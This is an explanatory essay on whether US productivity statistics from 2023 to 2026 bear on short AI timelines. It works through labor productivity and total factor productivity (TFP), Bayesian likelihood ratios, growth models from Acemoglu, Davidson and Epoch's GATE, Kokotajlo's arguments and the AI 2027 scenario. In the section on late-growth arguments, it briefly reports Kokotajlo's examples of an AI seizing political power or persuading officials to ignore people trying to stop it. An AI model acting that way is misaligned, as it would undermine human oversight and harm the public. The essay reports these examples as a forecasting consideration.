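# What short-timeline AI forecasts implied for productivity statistics, and what the statistics show

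## Productivity statistics, AI timelines and likelihood ratios

Productivity statistics measure how much an economy produces relative to the labor, machinery and other inputs it uses. Government agencies publish them, and economists have long used them to judge whether a new technology has changed the way people work. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, people have also discussed these statistics in a dispute over "AI timelines", which are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level of ability. Some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, within a few years. Such AI would presumably raise output per worker a great deal. If it were close, should productivity statistics already show some of that increase?

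The argument that productivity statistics should affect AI timelines is older than ChatGPT. In his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described two versions that he had heard but did not accept. The first is that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because AI that will add a lot to world output within a few years would already be adding at least a little. The second is that anyone who gives a 50% chance to transformative AI by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to world growth of 8% a year by 2025, since progress is typically continuous. World growth in 2025 was far below 8%, so anyone who accepts the second version should by now have cut most of the probability they gave to transformative AI by 2032.

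Kokotajlo replied that growth lags behind the AI capabilities that cause it. Companies have to design products, test them and build factories, and the first AI systems with a given skill may cost too much to replace many workers. He was more concerned with the "point of no return", after which people can do little to reduce the risks from AI. He argued that it could well come before growth speeds up, though it could also come after. His point about lags also applies to AI that does cognitive work, but without knowing how long the lag is, we can't tell whether 2023 to 2026 was too early to expect an effect on productivity.

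### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes two main productivity measures, defined in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of its methods handbook. One of them, labor productivity, is real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. The headline series covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, general government, private households and nonprofit institutions serving households. BLS leaves out the last three because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what their workers earn, a method that builds in little or no productivity growth. If AI made a government office twice as efficient, the headline figure would not include the gain.

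Labor productivity can rise without any new technique, simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labor and capital combined, so extra machines alone do not raise it. BLS bases it on a model by the economist Robert Solow, in which output Q depends on capital K and labor L:

Q = A × f(K, L)

The term A stands for the state of technology, and TFP growth is growth in A. Nobody observes A directly. BLS takes the growth of output, subtracts the growth of each input weighted by its share of income, and treats what remains as TFP growth. Rearranging the terms gives the link between the two measures:

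labor productivity growth ≈ TFP growth + (capital share × growth of capital per hour) + (labor share × growth of labor composition)

Economists call the middle term capital deepening. Labor composition stands for changes in the skills and experience of the workforce.

Suppose that capital per hour grows by 3% in a year and that capital's share is 40%. Capital deepening then contributes 1.2 percentage points to labor productivity growth. If labor productivity grew by 2.0% and labor composition contributed 0.2 points, TFP growth was 0.6%. If a data center boom raises growth in capital per hour to 4%, while labor composition and TFP growth contribute the same amounts as before, labor productivity growth rises to 2.4%. Building AI infrastructure can therefore raise measured labor productivity growth before AI has made the rest of the economy's work more efficient.

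TFP doesn't isolate technology either, because the remainder also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. The calculation also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale. BLS's *Productivity* lists labor productivity for the business sector as a quarterly series and TFP as an annual one. This difference in frequency is one reason why arguments about the latest data are nearly always about labor productivity.

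### Annual rates, levels and growth

US agencies express most quarterly changes "at an annual rate", meaning the change that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a full year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, divides the new quarter's level by the previous quarter's, raises the ratio to the fourth power and subtracts one. A 0.9% rise in productivity in one quarter therefore becomes an annual rate of about 3.6%, because 1.009 to the fourth power is about 1.036.

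Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. If productivity rose by 0.4% in each of three quarters and then by 0.9% in the fourth, year-on-year growth is about 2.1%, although the headline annual rate for the last quarter is 3.6%. BLS published the same two figures for the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The gap was wider in the third quarter of 2025, when productivity grew 4.9% at an annual rate and 1.9% year on year, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

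Comparing one quarter's annualized growth with growth over a full year can mislead. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) compares a headline figure of 1.8% for the last quarter of 2025 with a "cleaner" figure of 0.2% from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of using people and machines more intensively. The 1.8% is a single quarter's growth at an annual rate, while the 0.2% is growth over a year. Frey also calls both figures labor productivity, but the San Francisco page he links to is the bank's page on total factor productivity (TFP). These differences may explain some of the gap between the two figures.

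Expressing quarterly growth at an annual rate also magnifies noise, and early estimates are revised. BLS says that its third estimate of a quarter's productivity growth has differed from its first by between −1.0 and +1.4 percentage points about 80% of the time. An AI effect of a few tenths of a point would fall well within that range, so a single quarter provides almost no evidence about timelines. Averages over several years are better, but revisions can change them too.

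People also confuse a gain in the level of productivity with a gain in its growth rate. Suppose AI makes the economy 1% more productive, once, over the four years firms take to put it to use. Growth is about 0.25 percentage points a year higher for those four years, then returns to its old rate, and productivity stays 1% above its old path. If AI instead added 0.25 points a year permanently, productivity would be about 5% above the old path after twenty years, and the gap would keep widening. For the first four years, nobody could distinguish the two cases from the growth figures alone.

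The speed of adoption matters as much as the size of the gain. The same 1% gain spread over ten years adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity. But they say its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level, and that revolutionary technologies have historically been adopted slowly. A small measured effect today is therefore compatible with either a large or a small eventual gain.

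### Short and long timelines

Weighing the record requires hypotheses that cover every possibility. The short-timelines hypothesis is that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and the long-timelines hypothesis is that it arrives later or never. Exactly one of them is true, so a person who gives 30% to short timelines gives 70% to long ones. But the long-timelines hypothesis groups together people with very different views, such as a forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2032 and an economist who thinks it will never come.

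Published forecasts concern different milestones. A central one in the scenario *AI 2027* is a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does the programming of the best engineers, only faster and more cheaply. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". Many others forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which definitions vary; a report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines it as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. These milestones have different implications for output. Programmers work a small share of all hours, so a superhuman coder could exist for some time with little effect on national productivity. AI that can do nearly all cognitive work would have a much larger effect, at least once firms use it.

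Some definitions of transformative AI include economic growth. Kokotajlo quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks of it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, for example 30% a year instead of 3%, if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. Because her definition assumes this full use, AI could meet it while measured growth was still ordinary. Defining transformative AI by the work it can do, as above, avoids this problem and leaves the link between AI and growth to be established from evidence.

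### Two meanings of "null"

People who say that AI has had no effect on productivity may mean either that productivity growth has not risen or that it has risen but nobody can trace the rise to AI. These claims require different evidence.

Frey comes close to claiming that growth has not risen. He writes that the economy "has not played along" with the AI industry's confidence, and cites the 0.2% figure in support. The headline series does not fit that description well, since The Tribune reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) accept that growth has risen, but judge that most of the change came before the current AI innovations and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. Their point about timing goes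 a little further than saying that nobody can trace the rise to AI, because it gives a reason to look for the main cause elsewhere.

Measurement problems make the rise in productivity hard to trace, whether or not AI works. The US national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*), so economists have to infer its effect. The paper's main model associates AI with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but BEA's summary, *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact*, describes the findings as preliminary and sensitive to the choice of model. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026) lists further obstacles. Statisticians may credit AI's gains to capital deepening when they belong to TFP, or the reverse. The accounts miss some of the intangible investment that goes with new technology,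 such as the reorganization of work. In services, statisticians often infer output from revenue, so a firm that uses AI to cut its prices can look less productive than it is.

Economists disagree about whether AI's effect is visible yet. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas initially wrote that gains found in individual studies were not yet appearing in aggregate data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, he wrote that the data were showing signs of them and reported that the economists Jason Furman and Erik Brynjolfsson now agreed.

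A null result is a statistic or study that shows no AI effect on productivity distinguishable from zero. It is weaker evidence than slow growth would be. If productivity growth had stayed flat, AI's contribution would have to be small, unless something else was pulling growth down. When growth has risen for reasons economists dispute, AI could account for anywhere from none to all of the rise.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

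Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under short timelines divided by its probability under long timelines. A ratio above 1 favors short timelines, a ratio below 1 favors long ones, and a ratio of 1 favors neither. Someone who starts with a 30% belief in short timelines has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.429. A hypothetical likelihood ratio of 0.5 would reduce those odds to about 0.214, which corresponds to a probability of about 18% (0.214 / 1.214).

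The formula requires the probability of the evidence under both short and long timelines, and informal arguments about productivity tend to give only one. Some people reason that AI has hardly moved the aggregate figures, as one would expect if transformative AI were decades away. But one might also expect this if timelines were short. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes AI's aggregate impact so far as minimal and adds that this "is to be expected because adoption is still relatively low", while allowing that the impact this decade could be quite large. If the evidence has a probability of 90% under long timelines and 85% under short ones, the likelihood ratio is about 0.94, and a 30% belief in short timelines falls only to about 29%.

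A null result can be compatible with short timelines and still be evidence against them. If it has a probability of 40% under short timelines and 80% under long ones, it halves the odds of short timelines relative to long ones. Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" is often cited in this context, since a burst of productivity growth did follow in the late 1990s. The precedent shows that an important technology can be slow to appear in the statistics. But computers did not go on to do nearly all cognitive work, so the precedent makes a null result less surprising under long timelines too, and the likelihood ratio may barely change.

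The probability of a null result under short timelines is itself an average, because people who expect transformative AI by 2030 disagree about whether economic growth will rise sharply before it arrives (the early-growth version) or only when it arrives or later (the late-growth version). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a null result up to 2026 has a probability of 20% under the early-growth version and 80% under both the late-growth version and long timelines. Someone who thinks the early-growth version is twice as likely as the late-growth version gets an average of 40% and a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers a 30% belief in short timelines to 18%. Someone who thinks the late-growth version is twice as likely gets an average of 60% and a ratio of 0.75, which lowers the same belief only to 24%.

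## When growth models expect AI to appear in productivity data

The probability of a null result under short timelines depends on how growth behaves in the years before AI can do nearly all cognitive work. Economists and forecasters have built several models of those years. Few give a figure for any particular year, but with some arithmetic, most imply something about how growth from 2023 to 2026 should have looked if transformative AI were to arrive by the end of 2030.

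### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten, links AI's effect on particular tasks to its effect on the whole economy. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, then to a first approximation:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The share is measured by value, so each task is weighted by what the economy spends on it. If tasks worth 10% of GDP become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources, and TFP rises by about 2%.

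*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to AI. Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of US tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which together give 4.6% of all tasks. He averaged the results of two experiments to estimate that AI would save 27% of labor costs on these tasks. Labor makes up a little over half their cost, so the total saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu treats this as an upper limit because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on harder ones.

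A gain of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to detect in the official data. The table shows the gains that larger inputs or faster adoption would produce. The first row uses Acemoglu's inputs, and the other rows are hypothetical.

| Tasks affected | Cost saving | Total TFP gain | Per year, over ten years | Per year, over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points | 0.17 points |
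| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.29 points | 0.72 points |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.5 points | 6.3 points |

Faster adoption alone makes little difference to Acemoglu's result. For AI to have added one percentage point a year to TFP growth from 2023 to 2026, firms would have had to cut costs by about 20% on a fifth of all tasks within four years.

The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so the last row is only a rough guide. It also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, not new products or faster scientific research. More importantly for timelines, Acemoglu's inputs describe AI roughly as it was in 2023. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 can accept the multiplication but reject the 4.6%. His estimate implies that useful but limited AI would barely show up in the statistics, whether or not much better AI is about to follow.

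### Models in which growth rises early

The best-known formulation of the early-growth version of short timelines is AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff". Takeoff is the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. As Kokotajlo restates the definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World growth has recently averaged about 3%, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

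The definition can be met even if growth from 2023 to 2026 is ordinary. If the first one-year doubling starts in January 2031, the four-year doubling can run from 2027 to 2030, after the period in question. If the one-year doubling starts in January 2029, the latest possible four-year doubling runs from 2025 to 2028. Growth over those years might climb steadily, at 6%, 12%, 22% and 38%, and people would have noticed the 6% and 12%. But growth of 3%, 3%, 30% and 45% also doubles output, and the data to the end of 2026 would then look normal. Ruling out that path requires a separate assumption that growth rises gradually. The one-year doubling could also come some time after transformative AI, because it would require a huge expansion of physical production, and the four-year doubling could then start later too.

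In 2023 Tom Davidson built a more detailed model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy. It measures AI progress by the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year. As AI automates more tasks in the model, research on chips and software speeds up and output grows, which pays for larger training runs. In a simple version of the model, human investment alone would close the gap in about eight years. Including AI's own contribution and uncertainty about the inputs gives a median of about three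 years. A tenth of the simulations finish within 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5 years.

World output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labor, so Davidson values automating 20% of that work, the starting point of takeoff, at about $10 trillion a year if firms use the AI wherever it is profitable. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030 after a takeoff of median length, AI would reach the 20% mark around the start of 2028. For AI to reach it before the end of 2026, takeoff would have to last more than four years. Takeoff lasts that long in between 20% and 50% of Davidson's simulations, but the share is probably smaller if AGI arrives by 2030. He finds that takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to build, and his model's median date for AGI is 2043, so AGI by 2030 would mean that it was easier to build than he assumed.

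Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary, and smaller shares matter too. By the same calculation, AI that could automate 5% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year. If that share rose from almost zero to 5% between 2023 and 2026, and firms adopted the AI immediately, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual world growth. But firms take time to adopt technology, and the model ignores the lag between developing AI and deploying it. The model also assigns some probability to AI research being much easier to automate than other work. In that case, the early gains would occur inside AI companies, which employ too few people to have much effect on national productivity.

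The research institute Epoch AI released a newer model in March 2025, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025). In most growth models, labor is scarce because the population grows slowly. In GATE, investment in computing creates "digital workers", which do any task AI has learned to do. More investment therefore buys more labor as well as more machines, and part of the resulting output goes back into computing.

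The model also includes a brake. Tasks complement each other, so the tasks that AI cannot do hold back output, a problem economists call a Baumol effect. A parameter ρ (rho) sets its strength, and the further ρ is below zero, the stronger the brake. A simplified calculation with the model's production function shows why growth can nevertheless rise early. Suppose that AI has automated a fraction f of tasks, that digital workers are so plentiful that those tasks no longer limit output, and that everyone they displace moves to the remaining tasks. The combined labor input then rises by a factor of

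(1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

With f at 30% and ρ at its default of −0.65, the factor is about 2.5. If labor has an exponent of 0.6 in production and capital does not change, output rises by about 72%, or by about 39% if displaced workers leave the labor force. Either gain would imply very fast growth if it happened within a few years.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports full simulations in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires automating close to 50–70% of tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation after the simulations included three frictions: developers fail to capture all the benefits of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. That is about the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the 20th century.

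These figures link growth to a level of automation, but the model is much less useful for linking growth to a calendar year. Its default run has growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same run puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate project. One reason is that the model has a single planner with perfect foresight make every investment decision. Adding investor doubt and imperfect capture of research benefits lowers initial AI investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Since the default run did not match reality even in its first year, normal growth in 2026 would not count as a failed prediction of the model.

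GATE leaves out some factors that would delay growth and others that would speed it up. It has no slow spread of technology between firms and assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without robots, so it probably makes growth rise too early. It also leaves out TFP growth and AI's effect on research outside AI, both of which would make growth faster. (Official TFP could still rise in a world like GATE's, because BLS counts the hours of people but not of digital workers.) In its announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI describes growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% during automation but advises against reading the results as precise predictions. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as further work.

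The order of events in GATE may be more informative than its dates. Investment in chips and data centers comes first, drawing resources away from ordinary capital and initially adding little output. So even in this model, where growth rises long before full automation, a short-timeline path begins with an investment boom and unremarkable productivity, a pattern that an ordinary bubble could also produce.

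### Arguments that growth rises late

Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, lists ways growth could stay normal until very late. Because growth lags behind the capabilities that cause it, he compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use by extrapolating the world's temperature. Many of his examples concern danger more than productivity, such as an AI seizing political power or persuading officials to ignore the few people trying to stop it. These examples show that catastrophe could come before rapid growth, but not whether AI able to do most cognitive work could arrive without a visible rise in productivity. Several of his other arguments address that question.

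AI might gain the important skills at the same time. It would go from being able to do nothing important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply. Productivity would barely change before the last stage. This has become harder to believe since 2023, because companies sell AI that programs well but cannot do many other jobs.

Companies may also take longer to deploy AI than developers take to reach AGI. Kokotajlo imagines research tools improving so quickly that far more powerful AI exists by the time the first growth-raising products are in wide use. World growth could then go from 3% a year to 300% "without stopping at 30%". If AI takes three years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, as Davidson estimates, and firms need five years to adopt a new system, most of the gain from the 20% stage will appear after AGI. If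 firms need only one year, much of it will appear before.

Regulation could have a similar effect. Kokotajlo credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea that red tape may keep AI from transforming the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, as in a cold war, so technology that could raise output would never reach the market.

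High prices are a weaker reason to expect late growth. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too much to replace most workers. This price keeps growth low before human-level AI arrives, but it also makes the later rise more gradual. Because costs fall gradually, output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

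He also notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this historical comparison, which concerns conquest more than technology that does people's work.

Kokotajlo answers three objections in the essay. The first is that world output, though an imperfect proxy, is concrete and easy to measure. He replies that a definition should capture what matters, even if that makes it less precise. The second is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to be catastrophic, so some acceleration should come first. He replies that faster growth may require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that AI capable of this might already be dangerous. The 30% is only an example, but it matches the level at which growth can exceed 20% in GATE. The third is that big commercial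 uses should precede the point of no return, so their absence is some evidence against short timelines. He partly agrees, and suggests that the market value of leading AI projects is a better indicator than world output. Investors can react to expected profits years before those profits appear in GDP.

In a later review under the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was still unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. This is central to the disagreement because the late-growth view depends on deployment being slow compared with progress.

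Kokotajlo also explained in the comments that by accelerated growth he meant about 9% a year or more. A rise in world growth from 3% to 5% would be historic, but it would not count against his view. He never claimed that AI would have no measurable effect before the end, and a modest productivity gain could still come before a late acceleration in growth.

One commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* at LessWrong, a discussion site, argues that because people take time to think and to train, research cannot become drastically faster until AI no longer needs them, and that the speed-up would then be abrupt. Someone can also be very worried about AI and still expect ordinary economic statistics. Another commenter, for example, expects serious risks from AI persuasion within ten years but gives an 80% chance that language models will not push annual growth above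 20% in that time.

### The productivity J-curve

Growth may also appear late in the data because statisticians miss part of what firms produce. In a reply to Kokotajlo, the researcher Matthew Barnett quoted Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's growth textbook on how technologies such as steam engines and computers require costly restructuring and may at first reduce output and productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a related idea, with more attention to measurement, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

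To use a major new technology well, firms must redesign their processes, train their staff and gather data. This work is an investment because it raises later output. Statisticians count the hours spent on it but mostly do not count the work itself as output, so measured productivity understates the true gain while firms are reorganizing. Later, when the investment raises output, measured productivity growth overstates the gain because the investment behind the extra output was mostly left out of the statistics. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

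In a hypothetical economy, 100 hours of work produce 100 units of output. In the first year, AI makes every hour 2% more productive, but firms spend 3 of the 100 hours on reorganization. In the second year, AI adds another 2%, firms spend all 100 hours on ordinary production, and the earlier reorganization yields one extra unit.

| | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 98.9 | 105.0 |
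| Reorganization they do not count | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Measured productivity growth | – | −1.1% | 6.2% |
| Growth with reorganization included | – | 2.0% | 3.0% |

AI improved efficiency by 2% in each year, and the return on the reorganization added another percentage point of true growth in the second. Someone who saw only the official figures would conclude after the first year that AI had made the economy less productive, and after the second that a boom had begun.

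There is a limit to how much the J-curve can conceal. If s is the share of hours that firms spend on uncounted reorganization, then while s is small and before the work pays off:

measured growth ≈ true growth − yearly rise in s

Reorganization lowers measured growth only while s, its share of working hours, is rising. A true gain of 2 points a year would stay hidden for four years only if firms raised s by about 2 percentage points every year, until reorganization took up 8% of all working hours. Hiding an effect of a few tenths of a point would take a much smaller increase. The J-curve is therefore a good reason not to expect a small AI effect to show up in the data for 2023 to 2026, but it does not explain well why a very large one would be missing.

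Firms have to reorganize to use current AI whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2030, so the J-curve makes a null result more likely under both short and long timelines.

### Predictions for 2023 to 2026

Only Acemoglu's estimate converts easily into a number for these years, and the conversion assumes that the gain arrives evenly over the decade. The table's implications for short timelines assume transformative AI at the end of 2030.

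| Model or argument | Main result | Implication for 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP gain of at most 0.66% over ten years | About 0.07 points a year if spread evenly |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | About 19% growth a year for four years before the first one-year doubling | No prediction; normal growth is possible throughout if the one-year doubling starts in 2031 or later |
| Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy | About three years from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them | No published growth figure for these years; at the median, AI reaches 20% around the start of 2028 |
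| *GATE* | Growth of 12% to over 20% a year with 30–40% of tasks automated | No reliable prediction; its developers reject the default run's dates |
| Kokotajlo | Growth may stay below about 9% a year until very late | No numerical prediction; normal growth or a modest rise would both fit |
| Productivity J-curve | Measured growth is too low at first and too high later | No numerical prediction; a small AI effect could be hidden |

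## What AI 2027 and similar scenarios implied for 2025 to 2027

Written scenarios are more specific than growth models because their writers have to decide what happens in each year. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever American AI company is ahead. In 2025 the industry sells unreliable AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and in one of the two endings OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers for many of its events so that people can check them later (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). But it gives no figure for GDP or productivity in 2025 or 2026, so any implied figure has to be inferred from its other economic statements.

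AI 2027 presented 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later. It also expressed more confidence in its forecasts up to the end of 2026, which mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, than in those from 2027 onward, which depended on AI speeding up its own development.

### Economic statements for 2025 and 2026

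The table lists what happens to companies, workers and investors in the scenario before 2027.

| Period | Economic developments in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Mid 2025 | Personal-assistant agents struggle to find users. Coding agents sometimes save hours or days of work. Agents are unreliable and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies find uses for them. |
| 2025 as a whole | AI companies' revenues triple, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion, and yearly spending on data centers doubles to $400 billion. |
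| Early 2026 | With AI's help, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster. Some workers elsewhere automate routine parts of their jobs. |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. The stock market has risen 30% in the year. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing. |

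Most of this could happen in a year of ordinary growth. The 1.5x speedup in algorithmic progress applies to a single company, OpenBrain, which makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, so AI as a whole would improve about 1.25 times as fast. If OpenBrain had 3,000 employees, they would be about 0.002% of American workers, and even a large rise in their output would barely affect the national average.

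### From $35 billion of revenue to a productivity figure

OpenBrain's revenue is a better guide, because businesses rarely keep paying for a tool that costs more than it is worth to them. US GDP is about $32 trillion a year, so OpenBrain's $35 billion is about 0.11% of it. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, puts the leading company's 2026 revenue at $45 billion, or about 0.14% of GDP, but the difference is too small to matter here.

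In the scenario, other AI companies are only three to nine months behind OpenBrain, so their sales should also be substantial. If the whole industry earns two to three times as much as OpenBrain, total revenue is $70 billion to $105 billion.

Users may also gain more than they pay. When the scenario came out, OpenAI's "pro" subscription cost $200 a month. For a firm whose labor costs $50 an hour, that subscription pays for itself if it saves four hours a month. If it saves twenty hours, it is worth five times its price. A range of one to five times the price therefore seems reasonable for an average customer, though nobody knows the true figure. Putting the steps together:

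gain in output ≈ leader's revenue × (industry revenue ÷ leader's revenue) × (value to users ÷ price)

Dividing by GDP gives the gain in the level of output. Revenue from generative AI was close to zero in 2022, so nearly all of that gain would have arrived in the four years from 2023 to 2026. The *Compute Forecast* puts the leader's revenue at only $14 billion in 2025, so about 60% of the 2026 level would have been added in 2026.

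| Industry revenue in 2026 | Gain in the level of output by 2026 | Added to growth each year, 2023–2026 | Added to growth in 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion (leader only) | 0.1–0.5% | 0.03–0.14 points | 0.07–0.33 points |
| $70 billion | 0.2–1.1% | 0.05–0.27 points | 0.13–0.66 points |
| $105 billion | 0.3–1.6% | 0.08–0.41 points | 0.20–0.98 points |

A middle case, with $70 billion of revenue and a value of three times the price, comes to 0.16 percentage points a year over the four years and about 0.4 points in 2026. That is more than twice what Acemoglu's inputs imply, but well within the usual revisions to a single quarter's productivity growth. Even if every number in *AI 2027* had come true, economists would have had trouble finding AI in the productivity statistics before 2027. Only the largest figures in the last column would have been easy to detect, and economists could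 still have disagreed about their cause.

A rough check uses the pay of software developers, who would be the ones using the AI. They are about 1% of American workers and earn about twice the average, so they receive around 2% of total pay. If AI made them 25% more productive, the gain would be worth about 0.5% of total pay, or 0.3% of output. The 25% is hypothetical, but the result falls within the same range.

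Some of the simplifications make the estimate too high. The calculation divides AI companies' worldwide sales by US GDP alone. Many customers are consumers, and GDP counts what they pay but not the extra value they get in enjoyment or free time. Other simplifications make the estimate too low, because AI companies' revenue leaves out some uses of AI. People use free chatbots at work, and companies such as Google use their own models internally. In the scenario, firms can also run an open-weights model (one that anybody can download) about as good as OpenBrain's model from the year before.

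The estimate is for labor productivity. The effect on TFP would be smaller, because TFP growth excludes the contribution of the chips and buildings that produce the AI. OpenBrain spends more on computing in 2026 than it earns, so if its customers gained only what they paid, labor productivity would still rise a little, but TFP would not.

### October 2027

AI 2027 gives its clearest employment figures for October 2027. By then, according to a footnote, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and economists "remain split on its effects". Unemployment is one percentage point higher than a year earlier. OpenBrain had already released a cheap model in July that does better work than the company's typical employee.

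Suppose remote jobs made up a fifth of all hours worked in 2024. AI would then be doing 5% of the country's work. In an economy of 100 workers, AI replaces five. One becomes unemployed, in line with the footnote, and the other four find new jobs. If those four are as productive as before, the economy has 99 people plus AI that does the work of five, or the equivalent of 104 workers. With an exponent of 0.6 on labor and no extra capital, output rises by 2.4%. Hours fall by 1%, so labor productivity rises by about 3.4%.

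The effect on productivity depends on where people go. If the four produce only half as much in their new jobs, productivity rises by 2.2%. If firms add enough capital to match the larger supply of labor, it rises by about 5%. The footnote is also unclear about what counts as a remote job. If it includes every job that people could do remotely, remote jobs might account for a third of hours, and AI would be doing more than 8% of all work.

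In AI 2027, AI only starts to take jobs in late 2026, so most of the productivity gain would have to come in 2027. Added to ordinary growth of about 2%, that gain would bring productivity growth for the year to between 4% and 7%. Taken literally, the scenario therefore implied little effect on the data through 2026 and a large effect in 2027.

Acemoglu's estimate also involved about 5% of the economy's tasks, but his total gain was 0.66%. He assumed that AI helps people do those tasks a little more cheaply, while in *AI 2027* it does whole jobs at a small fraction of the wage. He also allowed ten years for adoption, most of which takes about one year in *AI 2027*. People who agree about how much of the economy AI will reach may therefore still disagree about the productivity effect, because they differ on how completely and how soon AI will replace the labor in those tasks.

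The *Compute Forecast* projects $140 billion of revenue for the leading AI company in 2027. If its rivals combined earn the same amount, customers will spend $280 billion on AI. American employers pay roughly $17 trillion a year in wages and benefits, and 5% of that is $850 billion, so customers would get about three dollars' worth of labor for each dollar they spend. That ratio is within the range of one to five, so the footnote and the revenue forecast are roughly consistent.

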